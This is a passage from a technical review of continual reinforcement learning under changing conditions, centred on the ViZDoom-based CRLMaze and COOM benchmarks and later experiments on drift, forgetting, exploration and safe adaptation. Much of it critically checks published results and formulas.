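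The third concerns the upper reference, an agent trained on all three maps at once. It did much better than any of the sequential agents, and Lomonaco and colleagues conclude that continual-learning methods have a long way to go. But it trained for 600 episodes in Light and Texture, where the sequential agents trained for 900 in total, and for 2,600 in Object and All, where they trained for 1,500. Its score is also a plain average over the three maps, so it can be compared with the final scores in the table but not with $A$.

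### What a fall in reward can mean

When reward drops after new wall textures appear, the network may no longer distinguish a lantern from the background. It may also recognise the lantern but turn too late, or take a wrong turn because it can't tell which corridor it is in. All three problems lower the reward, but they need different remedies.

The test scores sometimes indicate why an agent fails. After training on the first Object map, all four agents scored about −1,000 on the third, which they had not yet seen. An agent that touched nothing would score about 0, so these agents must have walked into many lanterns. The maze layout had not changed and they still knew how to move, so they probably failed to recognise the new objects. The scores barely differed between runs, so there may also be a limit on losses that Lomonaco and colleagues do not describe.

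For the 2017 Doom competition, Wydmuch and colleagues measured detection precision, the share of a program's shots fired while an opponent was visible, and shooting precision, the share that did damage. A program that often shoots when no opponent is visible has a perception problem, while one that shoots only when it sees an opponent, but misses, has an aiming problem. The organisers calculated both measures from internal game data that competitors did not receive, so a vision-only test can still use such data for diagnosis.

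The programs also navigated poorly on the larger, unfamiliar maps used in 2016. They aimed and shot competently but often circled in one place waiting for targets. They did not chase opponents who had left their field of view, so the organisers concluded that the programs did not use memory.

Another approach is to train and test the parts of an agent separately. *Where It Breaks* (2026) does this for a model that plays Pac-Man from screenshots. The researchers first trained the vision component to locate the contents of the grid, with the language component frozen, and the model answered 75.5% of 531 questions about the screen correctly. They then froze the vision component and trained the language component, which raised accuracy to 80.4%. This let them compare methods of control while perception stayed fixed.

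### Replacing the image with labels

If an agent has perfect perception, its remaining failures must have another cause. Huang (2024), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning in 3D Environments through Semantic Segmentation*, came close to providing this in ViZDoom by using segmentation, which assigns every pixel to a class, such as wall, medkit or enemy. Huang trained PPO agents for 4 million steps on one map, where they fought eight of the game's built-in opponents, and tested them on that map and two new ones. Map 2 is open with heavy fighting, while Map 3 has corridors in which agents tend to get stuck.

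Some agents received ordinary colour images, while others received only a segmentation mask, which is the image with each pixel replaced by its class. The training masks came from the game engine and were perfect. In testing, Huang used either perfect masks or masks predicted by a separate vision network, which made mistakes. Scores are kills minus self-inflicted deaths, averaged over games.

| Input during testing | Map 1 (trained) | Map 2 (new) | Map 3 (new) |
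|---|---|---|---|
| Colour image | 15.2 | 17.7 | 8.6 |
| One predicted mask | 15.0 | 13.9 | 7.8 |
| One perfect mask | 15.2 | about 15.3 | 9.1 |
| Last four perfect masks | 15.1 | 17.1 | 10.9 |

The difference in kills between predicted and perfect masks comes from errors in perception, since the policy is the same in both rows. It is negligible on the training map and larger on the new ones, where the vision network was less accurate. On Map 3, better perception adds 1.3 kills and a short memory of the last four masks adds another 1.8, so part of the problem there seems to be navigation. However, the agents with four masks also had a larger policy network, so memory may not account for all of the 1.8.

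Huang also repeated the CRLMaze idea on a small scale by changing the wall textures of the training map. The agent with colour images lost 11% of its score. Agents that received both the colour image and a mask lost 5% when a network predicted the mask and 1% when the mask was perfect, so most of the 5% loss came from errors in the predicted mask. Huang cautions that firm conclusions would need more textures. None of these agents kept learning after the change, so the experiment separates the causes of the initial drop but does not measure adaptation.

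The same method would work on CRLMaze. A perfect mask is identical before and after the wall texture changes, so an agent trained on masks should lose no performance in the Texture scenario. Any remaining drop at a switch would have another cause, such as unstable training.

### Adapting vision while the policy stays frozen

A robot cannot get labels from a game engine. *Self-Consistent Model-based Adaptation for Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Ying and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that repairs the images instead. The method first trains a policy and a world model, a network that predicts what the agent will see next, in a clean environment. When the images become cluttered, it freezes both and trains only a cleaning network, which converts each cluttered image into a clean one before it reaches the policy. This is a form of test-time adaptation, in which part of a trained system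 adjusts after deployment.

The cleaning network has no matching pairs of clean and cluttered images to train on, so it learns from three other signals. Its output must agree with what the world model predicts for the actions taken. A second network must be able to reconstruct the cluttered image from the cleaned one, which stops the cleaning network from producing a plausible picture of something else. Finally, the world model must be able to predict the reward from the cleaned images.

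Zhou and colleagues tested the method on simulated control tasks rather than ViZDoom. On five tasks with distracting video backgrounds, the frozen policy averaged 841 points after the cleaner had trained for 400,000 steps. On most tasks, it came within 10% of its final score after a tenth of that training. Without the reward signal, the average was 317, and the cleaner tended to lose small but essential details, such as the ball in a ball-in-cup task. An earlier method that adjusts the policy's own visual layers without using rewards averaged 159.

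If the score recovers, this design gives fairly direct evidence that the skill survived, because the policy's weights never change and any regained reward must come from better images. If the score does not recover, the cause is less clear, because the policy may be unsuited to the new conditions or the cleaner may be poor. The researchers also attached a cleaner trained with one policy to a different policy, in a test that hid a quarter of each image, and the second policy's average score rose from 276 to 519.

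Results are harder to interpret when the part of the agent that produces actions is adapted instead. *VLA-ZO* (2026) updates this part in robot models after the camera has moved. A recovery in performance does not necessarily mean that control was at fault, because the change was entirely visual and later layers can learn to compensate for distorted features. The study's main contribution is speed. Reusing intermediate calculations cut one adaptation run from 38,487 seconds to 1,504.

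Zhou and colleagues' theory assumes that clutter never destroys information, so each cluttered image corresponds to exactly one clean image. Repainting the walls in CRLMaze would satisfy this assumption as long as every object remained distinguishable. The Light scenario would violate it, because a column hidden in darkness does not appear in the image. The good results with a quarter of the image hidden suggest that a policy can tolerate some missing information if it remembers earlier images. CRLMaze's agents have no such memory, so darkness makes the task harder for them as well as changing its appearance.

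## COOM: sequences of first-person tasks

In CRLMaze, the agent's goal stays the same. *COOM* (Continual DOOM; Tomilin, Fang and colleagues, 2023) is a larger set of ViZDoom tasks in which both the goal and the appearance can change. It follows most of the procedure of Continual World, the robot-arm benchmark, but its agents learn from images.

### Eight scenarios

| Scenario | What the agent has to do | Measure | Third button |
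|---|---|---|---|
| Pitfall | Get down a long corridor without falling into a pit | Distance | Jump |
| Arms Dealer | Pick up weapons and deliver them to a platform | Deliveries | Run |
| Hide and Seek | Escape from enemies in a maze | Frames alive | Run |
| Floor is Lava | Stand on platforms that appear in a room full of lava | Frames alive | Run |
| Chainsaw | Find enemies that cannot move and kill them at close range | Kills | Attack |
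| Raise the Roof | Press wall switches to stop the ceiling from coming down | Frames alive | Use |
| Run and Gun | Find enemies that cannot move and shoot them | Kills | Attack |
| Health Gathering | Collect health kits on a harmful floor | Frames alive | Run |

The agent receives its last four images in colour, each reduced to 84 × 84 pixels. At each step it chooses whether to move forward, whether to turn left, right or not at all, and whether to press a third button, which gives 12 possible actions. This button's effect depends on the scenario, so the same network output fires a gun in Run and Gun and makes the agent run in Hide and Seek. Tomilin and colleagues acknowledge that this may confuse an agent that has to remember several tasks.

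The training rewards give the agent more guidance than the measures in the table. In Health Gathering, the agent earns 0.01 for each step it survives and 15 for each kit, so it doesn't have to discover that kits matter. Surviving a full 2,500-step episode earns 25 points, less than collecting two kits.

### Sequences that change the look, the goal or the difficulty

The cross-domain sequence CD8 consists of eight versions of Run and Gun: Obstacles, Green, Resized, Monsters, Default, Red, Blue and Shadows. The goal and the map layout stay the same. Most versions change the textures or the size or visibility of the targets, but Obstacles adds 25 torches that block the agent's path, and Monsters replaces the targets with other creatures. These creatures stand still according to the paper, but move and fight back according to the project page. The shorter sequence CD4 uses only the last four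 versions, so it comes closer to a test of vision alone.

The cross-objective sequence CO8 runs through the eight scenarios in the order of the table. Some of their goals conflict. Chainsaw and Run and Gun reward the agent for approaching enemies, while Hide and Seek penalizes it for letting them get close. Floor is Lava rewards staying on one spot, while most of the others reward constant movement. CO4 uses only the last four scenarios, which avoids the sharpest conflicts by omitting Hide and Seek and Floor is Lava. CD16 and CO16 repeat the eight-task sequences.

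The hard sequence, COC, contains a harder version of each CO8 task. Arms Dealer offers one weapon at a time instead of five, on a larger map. Chainsaw starts with 5 enemies instead of 20, and each has 50 health points instead of 1. In Pitfall, the chance that a floor square is a pit rises to 0.7. The corridor is seven squares wide, so about 8% of rows would be all pits, and an agent that couldn't jump over them would be stuck.

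The paper is inconsistent about some of these settings. The share of Floor is Lava squares that become platforms falls from 30% to 5% in one passage and from 10% to 2% in another, while a third gives 20% for the ordinary version. Anyone reproducing the results has to take the values from the code.

### The protocol

Agents train on each task for 200,000 steps, a fifth of the number Continual World allows. Every 1,000 steps, the researchers test the agent for ten episodes on every task in the sequence, including those it hasn't reached. They ran each method ten times with different random seeds. COOM's code documentation lists a default of three test episodes, and its commands for the paper's experiments don't change that, so the published curves may be based on fewer episodes than the paper states.

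Every method builds on SAC. The agent knows which task it faces during both training and testing, and it has a separate output head for each one. When the task changes, the program empties the replay buffer, resets the learning rate and has the agent act at random for 10,000 steps. The buffer holds 50,000 samples, enough for the last quarter of a task. Most continual-learning methods protect only the actor from forgetting and leave the critic free to change.

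COOM converts each task's raw measure into a success score, where 0 is the performance of a random agent and 1 is that of a SAC agent trained until it stops improving.

### What the main results show

The first six columns of numbers give average performance on each sequence and overall. The last two give forgetting and forward transfer, averaged over all five sequences.

| Method | CD4 | CO4 | CD8 | CO8 | Hard | Mean | Forgetting | Forward transfer |
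|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PackNet | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| ClonEx-SAC | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.73 | −0.01 | 0.06 |
| L2 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.64 | −0.02 | −0.23 |
| EWC | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.56 | 0.00 | −0.43 |
| MAS | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
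| VCL | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.62 | −0.01 |
| A-GEM | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.11 |

Perfect Memory, which keeps all past experience, scored 0.89 on both four-task sequences, CD4 and CO4. The researchers did not run it on longer sequences. It had failed on Continual World, scoring 0.12, but that sequence had twenty tasks.

PackNet ranks first only because of the hard sequence. On the other four sequences, ClonEx-SAC is ahead by less than 0.01 on average. Its lead on CO8 is larger, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.89 ± 0.07 against 0.82 ± 0.09). The project page also swaps the scores of MAS and EWC, but the individual results in the paper confirm the paper's order.

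VCL and A-GEM, two methods designed to prevent forgetting, did worse than fine-tuning even after a long search for better settings. On average, they also led to more forgetting than fine-tuning, which has no protection against it.

The fine-tuned agent forgot more on CD8 (0.75) than on CO8 (0.48), even though the goal never changes in CD8. Tomilin and colleagues conclude from the similar overall scores that changes in appearance alone are challenging enough for these methods. But some of the forgetting may come from using separate heads. When tested on Green, the agent uses the head it trained on Green, but the layers beneath that head have since changed to suit other versions. The agent might play Green well with its newest head, because the goal is the same. The paper doesn't test this, so it is unclear how much of the 0.75 is lost skill and how much is a mismatch between an old head and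 new features.

The hard sequence is less informative about continual learning than its place in the benchmark suggests. No method scored above 0.20. Forgetting was between 0.00 and 0.16 because the agents learned too little to have much to forget. A method could raise its score a lot just by exploring better within each task. It is also unclear how the researchers obtained the results, because the paper lists scores for eight methods, while the code's documentation describes running the hard sequence only with PackNet and with sparse rewards.

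### Why EWC and L2 have negative transfer

EWC and L2 forgot almost nothing but learned new tasks more slowly than an agent trained from scratch. EWC's forward transfer was −0.41 on CD4, −0.77 on CO4, −0.55 on CD8 and −0.38 on CO8. Both methods penalise weight changes from the first step of a new task, when the agent most needs to change its behaviour.

Two further results fit this account. When Tomilin and colleagues recorded which actions the agents chose, L2 seemed to fix the mix of actions after the first task, even for tasks the agent had not yet trained on. They also compared scores on CO4 with scores on the last four tasks of CO8, which are the same tasks in the same order. With the four extra tasks first, fine-tuning's score rose from 0.50 to 0.69, while L2's fell from 0.80 to 0.54. The earlier tasks gave both agents useful experience, but L2 also had more old weights to stay close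 to.

A weaker penalty led to more forgetting with no noticeable gain in learning. MAS and VCL also penalise weight changes, but their transfer was close to zero on average, and they forgot much more. PackNet avoids the trade-off because it freezes some weights completely and leaves the rest free.

The size of these negative numbers is hard to interpret, because COOM uses Continual World's forward transfer formula, which divides by the fresh agent's room for improvement. If the fresh agent's average score during training on CO4 was 0.5, EWC's −0.77 means EWC averaged about 0.12, which would be near-total failure. If the fresh agent averaged 0.7, EWC averaged about 0.47, which would be a moderate delay.

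### The printed formula for average performance

The paper defines average performance as

$$P = \frac{1}{N}\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=0}^{T} f_i(\text{score}_t)$$

where $N$ is the number of tasks, $T$ is the number of steps in the whole sequence and $f_i$ converts the raw measure for task $i$ into a success score. Read literally, this averages each task's score over the entire run, including the time before the agent trains on it.

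Suppose an agent scores 0 on a task until training on it begins, then masters it instantly and never forgets it. On eight tasks, it would have a perfect score on the first task for all eight training periods, on the second for seven, and on the last for one. Its average performance would be

$$\frac{8+7+6+5+4+3+2+1}{8 \times 8} = \frac{36}{64} \approx 0.56$$

On four tasks the printed formula's maximum would be 10/16, or about 0.63, yet the paper reports 0.87 for PackNet on CO4 and 0.89 for ClonEx-SAC on CO8. The cross-domain sequences are weaker evidence of a problem, because an agent that has learned one version of Run and Gun may do well on the next before training on it. On CO8, however, the paper notes that agents show no notable performance on a task before they train on it, so the printed formula can't have produced these numbers.

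The paper's other formulas also contain slips. The forgetting formula uses an undefined symbol, and the forward transfer formula sums one term too many. A misprint is therefore the most likely explanation, but it is less clear what the researchers actually computed.

One candidate is the final average, the mean score over all tasks at the end of the sequence. According to the project page, the agent should have mastered every task by then. *MEAL*, a later benchmark with the same first author, follows COOM's metrics and defines its main score as this mean.

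But the final average doesn't fit all the published numbers. It equals the average score just after training on each task, minus 7/8 of the forgetting, because forgetting counts for only seven of the eight tasks. Fine-tuning had forgetting of 0.75 on CD8. If no score can exceed 1, its final average could be at most 1 − 0.75 × 7/8, or 0.34, but the paper reports 0.45. A-GEM and VCL also exceed the corresponding limit on some sequences. The published numbers could still be final averages if success scores can exceed 1, which would happen if an agent outperformed the SAC reference and the researchers did not cap its score.

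The other candidate is a running average over only the tasks met so far, which Pan and colleagues use in their survey. An agent that learned each CD8 task instantly and then immediately lost 0.75 of it would score about 0.50 on this measure, so 0.45 is plausible. COOM's *Result Module* documentation points to a script that calculates the main results but does not give the formula.

The final average depends only on what the agent can do at the end, while the running average also rewards fast learning and gives early tasks more weight. PackNet and ClonEx-SAC are only 0.01 apart, so the choice of average could easily reverse their order. Using the printed formula would be worse, because even a perfect method would appear to score below the published baselines.

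### Variations on the methods

Tomilin and colleagues changed one part of the setup at a time and measured average performance on CO8 again. Random convolution distorts each image with a random filter, random shift moves the image by up to four pixels, and random noise adds small errors to it. The LSTM is a recurrent network that carries information from one step to the next. A dash marks combinations they did not report.

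| Method | Default | Convolution | Shift | Noise | LSTM | Single head | Critic penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClonEx-SAC | 0.89 | 0.26 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| PackNet | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| L2 | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| EWC | 0.65 | – | – | – | – | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| MAS | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
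| Fine-tuning | 0.44 | – | – | – | – | 0.13 | – |
| VCL | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| A-GEM | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.28 |

Shifts and noise made little difference to the better methods. Random convolution badly hurt every method except PackNet. The researchers think it led agents to learn a poor policy on the first tasks, and that PackNet could recover because it frees some of its weights after each task.

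The LSTM results are too poor to show whether memory helps. Four of the six methods tested could not learn even one task with the LSTM, which points to a training problem. Memory ought to be useful because the agent's four input images span less than half a second of play, so an enemy that leaves its view in Hide and Seek soon disappears from its input. A-GEM improved with the LSTM, and the researchers suggest that the recurrent network helps it retrieve relevant experience from storage. That explanation is doubtful because A-GEM uses stored experience only to adjust weight updates, and the researchers say it needs more analysis.

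Penalising changes to the critic cut the scores of L2, EWC and MAS by more than half, in line with earlier findings from Continual World. It barely affected ClonEx-SAC and VCL.

A single output head lowered every score. L2 lost the most (0.45), followed by EWC (0.33), fine-tuning (0.31) and MAS (0.29). The single-head agent still received the task number as an input, so the experiment does not test what happens without task labels. COOM's code has an option to hide the task number during testing, but the paper reports no results for it.

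### Ten passes through the sequence

To check for loss of plasticity, the researchers trained a plain SAC agent on CO4 and CO8, repeating each sequence ten times without resetting the agent's weights. They halved the training time to 100,000 steps per task, which they had found sufficient, so the CO8 run lasted 8 million steps. They used five seeds and plotted the raw measure for each task, such as kills or frames alive.

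On CO4, the agent reached about the same peak performance on every pass. On CO8, performance on most tasks dipped midway through the run and then recovered. Tomilin and colleagues conclude that SAC does not lose plasticity on COOM. In Continual World, by contrast, forward transfer was lower on the second pass for every method.

COOM's result covers a narrow case. The agent repeated the same four or eight tasks, so it had nothing new to learn after the first pass. A network that had become worse at learning unfamiliar tasks might still regain familiar ones at full speed, because its weights would retain some of what it knew. The program also emptied the buffer and reset the learning rate at each switch, which would not happen in an environment without announced changes. The researchers did not repeat the test with EWC or PackNet, whose penalties and frozen weights are more likely to cause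 problems over 80 visits.

### The cost of keeping everything

Most methods took 16 to 17 hours for one run of CD4 on a machine with two graphics cards, while A-GEM took about 20 and Perfect Memory about 25. Memory use differed more. Perfect Memory used over 500 GB and most other methods about 35 GB, so the researchers left Perfect Memory out of the eight-task sequences.

Much of that memory use seems to come from how the program stores images. Each sample contains four images from before the action and four from after it. If every colour value takes four bytes, one sample needs about 677 kilobytes. The ordinary buffer of 50,000 samples would take 34 GB and Perfect Memory's buffer of 800,000 would take 542 GB, which matches the reported figures. But consecutive samples share most of their images, and one byte is enough for each colour value. A program that stored every image once, with one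 byte per colour value, would need about 17 GB for CD4 and 34 GB for an eight-task sequence, no more than the ordinary agents used. Keeping all the data may therefore be a practical baseline for COOM, although it would still take longer to run.

### What later work has done with COOM

Researchers seem to have cited COOM more often than they have run it. ViZDoom's *Third-party environments* lists it, Pan and colleagues include it in their comparison of benchmarks, and Meinert and colleagues cite it in their 2026 paper. However, researchers have often tested new methods on other benchmarks. *Data Augmentation for Continual RL via Adversarial Gradient Episodic Memory* (2024) adds augmentation to EWC and PackNet on sequences of robot-arm tasks. *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the twenty tasks of Continual World and two sequences of Atari tasks.

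PackNet did well on COOM and again scored highest on *MEAL*, the benchmark for teams of agents. But it averaged 0.24 on the Continual World sequence in *Self-Composing Policies*, while Wołczyk and colleagues had measured 0.80 on the same sequence. Differences in implementation can evidently matter as much as differences between methods, so COOM's ranking should be checked with independent runs on the same ViZDoom tasks.

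### Labels, a fixed order and eight tasks

Tomilin and colleagues attribute PackNet's success partly to the task label and partly to short sequences with clear boundaries. With only eight tasks, each one gets a large share of PackNet's network. The paper's only sixteen-task results are for PackNet on CO16, whose second half repeats the first, so COOM does not test what happens when a network runs out of capacity for new skills.

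With labels, the agent also knows which scenario it is in, so it doesn't risk using the wrong policy. Without them, it would have to work out from the screen and its rewards whether to hunt enemies or flee from them, and what the third button does. The scenarios look different enough that a network could probably learn to tell them apart, but it would have to do so while still learning to play them.

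All the published results use one order of tasks. The researchers expected the order to matter, since most methods depend heavily on what they learn from the first task, but the extra runs would have taken too much compute. Averaged over the methods, forgetting was highest on Pitfall (0.38) and much lower on Run and Gun (0.16). These scores can't be used to tell which task is harder to remember, because Pitfall always comes first and seven later tasks interfere with it, while only one follows Run and Gun. PackNet freezes the weights for old tasks, yet its forgetting was 0.18 on Pitfall and −0.18 on Floor is Lava, so differences of that size on a single task may be noise.

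COOM's changes are all sudden, equally spaced and announced. The researchers acknowledge that the benchmark does not test whether an agent can detect a change or cope with continuous drift. ViZDoom could be used to test both. For example, the targets in Shadows could dim gradually over a million steps, and an agent could return to Hide and Seek after an unpredictable interval.

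## Experiments that vary the schedule and kind of change

Outside benchmarks such as COOM, conditions can change slowly (a robot's bearings wear out), regularly (traffic jams come back every morning) or without warning (a limb breaks). Several recent experiments vary the schedule, the kind of change or both, and some of their results conflict with those from fixed task sequences.

### Shape, size, recurrence and warning

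A change can be abrupt, linear, periodic or random. Even when the total change is the same, its shape affects how much reward an agent loses. Suppose the value of a medkit falls from 1 to 0, and the agent corrects its estimate by a tenth of the error each time it picks one up. Avoiding medkits is always worth 0.5. If the value falls all at once, the agent picks up seven more medkits before its estimate drops below 0.5, and loses 3.5 in total. If the value falls by 0.01 per pickup, the estimate is about 0.1 too high. The agent then switches about ten pickups too late, but the two options are still almost equally good during that time, so it loses about 0.5.

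Experiments vary the size of a change, which determines how much of the old policy still works, and whether earlier conditions return, which determines whether old knowledge will be useful again. They also differ in whether the agent is told about changes.

### How frequency reverses a ranking

The time between changes matters only relative to the time an agent needs to learn. In a hypothetical example, a slow learner's score rises linearly from 0 to 0.9 over 200,000 steps, while a fast learner reaches its ceiling of 0.6 in 20,000 steps. Both start again from 0 after every change. A third agent follows a fixed compromise policy that scores 0.3 in all conditions. The table shows their average scores over the whole run.

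| Steps between changes | Slow learner | Quick learner | Fixed compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | **0.81** | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| 200,000 | 0.45 | **0.57** | 0.30 |
| 50,000 | 0.11 | **0.48** | 0.30 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.15 | **0.30** |

The slow learner earns the most reward when changes are more than 280,000 steps apart. When they are less than 20,000 steps apart, the agent that doesn't adapt earns more than either learner. Any of the three could therefore appear best in an experiment that tested only one interval.

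The ranking can reverse again when conditions recur. If the world alternates between two conditions every 50,000 steps for a million steps, and the slow learner can resume learning in each condition where it left off, it gets 500,000 steps of practice in each. Its average then rises from 0.11 to 0.72, above the quick learner's 0.48.

Task-sequence experiments usually exclude the lower rows of the table by design. *Demonstration-Guided Continual Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Environments*, for example, assumes that each task lasts long enough for the agent to learn it. That assumption is reasonable for a study of retention, but it favours agents that learn slowly and eventually perform well.

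### Drift in one direction

*NS-Gym* (2025) is a toolkit for building environments that change during a run. Researchers can vary a physical parameter of a standard task, such as balancing a pole on a cart. A scheduler sets when the parameter changes and a separate update function sets how it changes, so researchers can test the same kind of change on different schedules. They can also choose whether the agent is told nothing, told that a change has happened, or told both that it has happened and how large it is.

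In *Space-Sampled Value Decay*, Störck, Hartmann and colleagues (2026) used NS-Gym to imitate wear. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole, and MountainCar, where it drives an underpowered car up a hill, the force available to the agent decreases over time. In InvertedPendulum, the mass of the cart decreases. At each opportunity, the change happens with a certain probability, so its timing differs between runs. The researchers also built two tasks that change the rewards. MultiPadLunarLander switches which of two landing pads gives the reward, and ChooseBox reverses the rewards for two boxes at fixed times. Every agent trains in a single copy of the environment and receives no signal of the changes.

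In MountainCar, an agent that learned with a strong engine may keep high estimates for positions from which the weakened car can no longer reach the top. It rarely visits those positions again, so nothing corrects the estimates. The researchers' method picks random states and pulls their estimated values towards a neutral baseline $b$:

$$Q(s',a) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q(s',a) + \eta\, b$$

where $\eta$ is the forgetting rate. Estimates for states that the agent still visits recover through ordinary learning, while the others fade.

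Störck and colleagues also calculated when forgetting is worthwhile. Let $D$ be the distance between the true value and the baseline, and let $S$ be the error of the old estimate when the agent last updated it, plus the most the true value could have drifted since. Their bound on the current error is a weighted average of $S$ and $D$, so the agent minimizes it by forgetting everything if $S > D$ and nothing if $S < D$. Suppose the true value is 5, the baseline is 0, the old error was 1, and the value can drift by up to 0.01 per step. Forgetting then becomes better after 400 steps without an update. In practice the agent doesn't know $S$ or $D$, so the method uses a forgetting rate between 0 and 1.

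The researchers added the method to DQN and SAC. It increased the average reward during training in all six non-stationary environments (counting the discrete and continuous versions of the lunar lander separately). It also beat regular resets of the network in all six, and a penalty that pulls the weights towards their initial values in four. Plain PPO had the highest reward in CartPole, MountainCar and the discrete lunar lander. PPO learns only from recent experience, so outdated samples don't interfere with its training. However, it failed to learn ChooseBox, and its return on InvertedPendulum dropped sharply.

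The method has to generate plausible states at random. This is easy for a cart's position and speed, but hard for images, so using it in ViZDoom would take extra work.

### Drift that comes back

Chua, Precup and Richards (2026), in *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features*, reach almost the opposite conclusion. They changed the mass of four simulated bodies, including a cheetah and a humanoid, every ten episodes, following a noisy sine wave. They also built a first-person task in which the agent receives only images and moves through four rooms towards one of two coloured boxes. The floor is slippery, so the agent's chosen action is sometimes replaced with another, with a probability that also follows a noisy sine wave. They also used a non-periodic version of the wave and Ornstein–Uhlenbeck drift, a random process that keeps returning towards its average.

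They compared methods that protect old knowledge with methods that renew the network's ability to learn, for example by resetting its last layers halfway through training. In the humanoid walking task, the protective methods did better. The strongest of these was synaptic consolidation, which keeps several copies of the network's weights and updates them at different speeds. The first copy, $\theta_1$, learns from new experience. Each copy between the first and the last then moves towards its two neighbours:

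$$\theta_k \leftarrow \theta_k + \eta_k\left[g_{k-1,k}(\theta_{k-1}-\theta_k) + g_{k,k+1}(\theta_{k+1}-\theta_k)\right]$$

Later copies have smaller step sizes $\eta_k$ and weaker connections $g$, so they change more slowly and preserve a longer history. They also pull the first copy back towards what worked in the past. Consolidating successor features, which predict what the agent will encounter, helped more than consolidating estimates of reward.

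Chua and colleagues conclude that stability matters more than plasticity when changes are gradual. But the drift in their experiments stays within a fixed range, so the agent repeatedly meets conditions similar to earlier ones. In Störck's MountainCar, the engine gradually loses power and never regains it, and discarding old estimates helps. Whether conditions return explains this difference at least as well as how gradually they change. An experiment could separate the two factors by testing gradual drift in which conditions never return and abrupt changes in which they do.

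In the four-room task, the rewards for the two boxes also swap abruptly, and the agent goes through both versions of the task twice. Results from this environment therefore combine the effects of a slow change in dynamics and sudden changes of goal.

*Demonstration-Guided Continual Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Environments* tests one of the missing combinations, with abrupt changes between tasks. Resetting both the actor and the critic was important for its method's performance. The method stores successful action sequences outside the network, so a reset does not erase everything the agent knows. This may explain why resets helped there but did poorly in the drifting environments.

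*MORPH* (2026) shows that the number of times earlier conditions recur can matter too. It tests teams of warehouse robots under repeating patterns of demand, and measures recovery time as the number of steps until deliveries are back to 90% of their baseline rate. The recovery time of its method fell from 36.9 steps on the third phase to 17.7 on the sixth. A version that resets recovered faster at first, taking 31.4 steps on the third phase and 17.1 on the fourth, but its deliveries declined more in later phases. An experiment that stopped after the fourth phase would therefore have favoured resetting. The variance is large, so the recovery times are only supporting evidence.

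### Exploring more after a change

An agent that has settled on a good policy tries few alternatives, which slows it down after a change. *Tracking Drift* studies how much random exploration to add. In SAC and similar algorithms, an entropy weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly the agent prefers randomness. If the best policy moves by $\xi$ in one step, the study's bound on the loss for that step is

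$$C_1\frac{\xi}{\lambda} + C_2\lambda$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. Too little exploration makes the agent slow to follow the change, and too much wastes reward while nothing is changing. The best weight is $\lambda = \sqrt{C_1\xi/C_2}$, so a change four times as large calls for twice as much exploration.

The agent can't observe $\xi$, so the method estimates it from the agent's errors in predicting future reward and sets $\lambda$ from the average estimate since the start of the run. As written, this rule responds weakly to late changes. If the estimate is 0 at first and then 1 for 1,000 steps, the square root of the average reaches 0.30 when the change comes at step 10,000 but only 0.03 when it comes at step 1,000,000. The proof also requires a learning rate that never decreases and ties that rate to $\lambda$, so it does not cover reducing exploration again in calm periods,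 which is the purpose of the method.

The experiments are broader than the theory, covering 12 tasks, from a small navigation problem to large robot simulations, with four versions of the learning algorithm and four schedules: abrupt, linear, periodic and mixed. Adaptive exploration reduced the performance lost to drift and sped up recovery from abrupt changes. This is one of the few findings checked under several schedules on the same tasks. However, the researchers chose the drift sizes by hand, making them large enough to affect performance visibly but small enough for the agents to learn. The results therefore don't cover tiny changes, where extra exploration might do more harm than good, or very large ones.

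An agent can also explore more when a detector signals a change. The agent in *Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces* (2026) runs a statistical test on its rewards and returns to fully random exploration when the test detects a change. The comparison agent used ordinary Q-learning with a fixed learning rate and exploration that only declined. In a traffic-light task, congestion increased at episode 3,000, and the detector caught the change early enough for the agent to recover quickly. The detector missed the change when traffic eased, although both agents improved anyway. Like CRLMaze's detector, it can easily miss a change that raises reward, and the agent may then keep using a policy suited to heavy traffic.

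### Robots that lose a limb

Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, study abrupt changes that could make the agent break a rule. A simulated cheetah learns to run but must stay below 3.2096 metres per second. The researchers change its body every million steps, in the order intact, back leg missing, intact, front leg missing, back leg missing, intact, front leg missing, intact. Each damaged body returns after two other phases, so the design tests retention as well as adaptation. They damage a four-legged ant in a similar way. In a third benchmark, a robot arm performs tasks from Continual World next to a coffee mug, and the agent incurs a cost if it tips the mug over. The task changes every two million steps, and the arm goes through the sequence twice.

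Coursey and colleagues signal each switch to the agent so that they can test the learning methods without also testing change detection.

Each step above the speed limit adds a cost of 1, and the agent has to keep its expected total cost below a set threshold. Methods designed for safety and methods designed against forgetting generally failed to both stay safe and avoid forgetting. The researchers also built two versions of EWC for this setting, but these only partly resolved the conflict.

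Because the limit applies to an average, an agent can meet it and still behave dangerously just after a change. Suppose the limit is 25 violations per episode, averaged over a phase of 1,000 episodes with 1,000 steps each. An agent that speeds on every step of the first 20 episodes and on five steps of each later episode averages 24.9 violations, so it meets the limit despite speeding for the first 20,000 steps. Counting violations separately for the period immediately after each switch would reveal this. The reward needs to be reported alongside that count, because a damaged robot that can barely move will not exceed a speed limit.

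### Changing one component at a time

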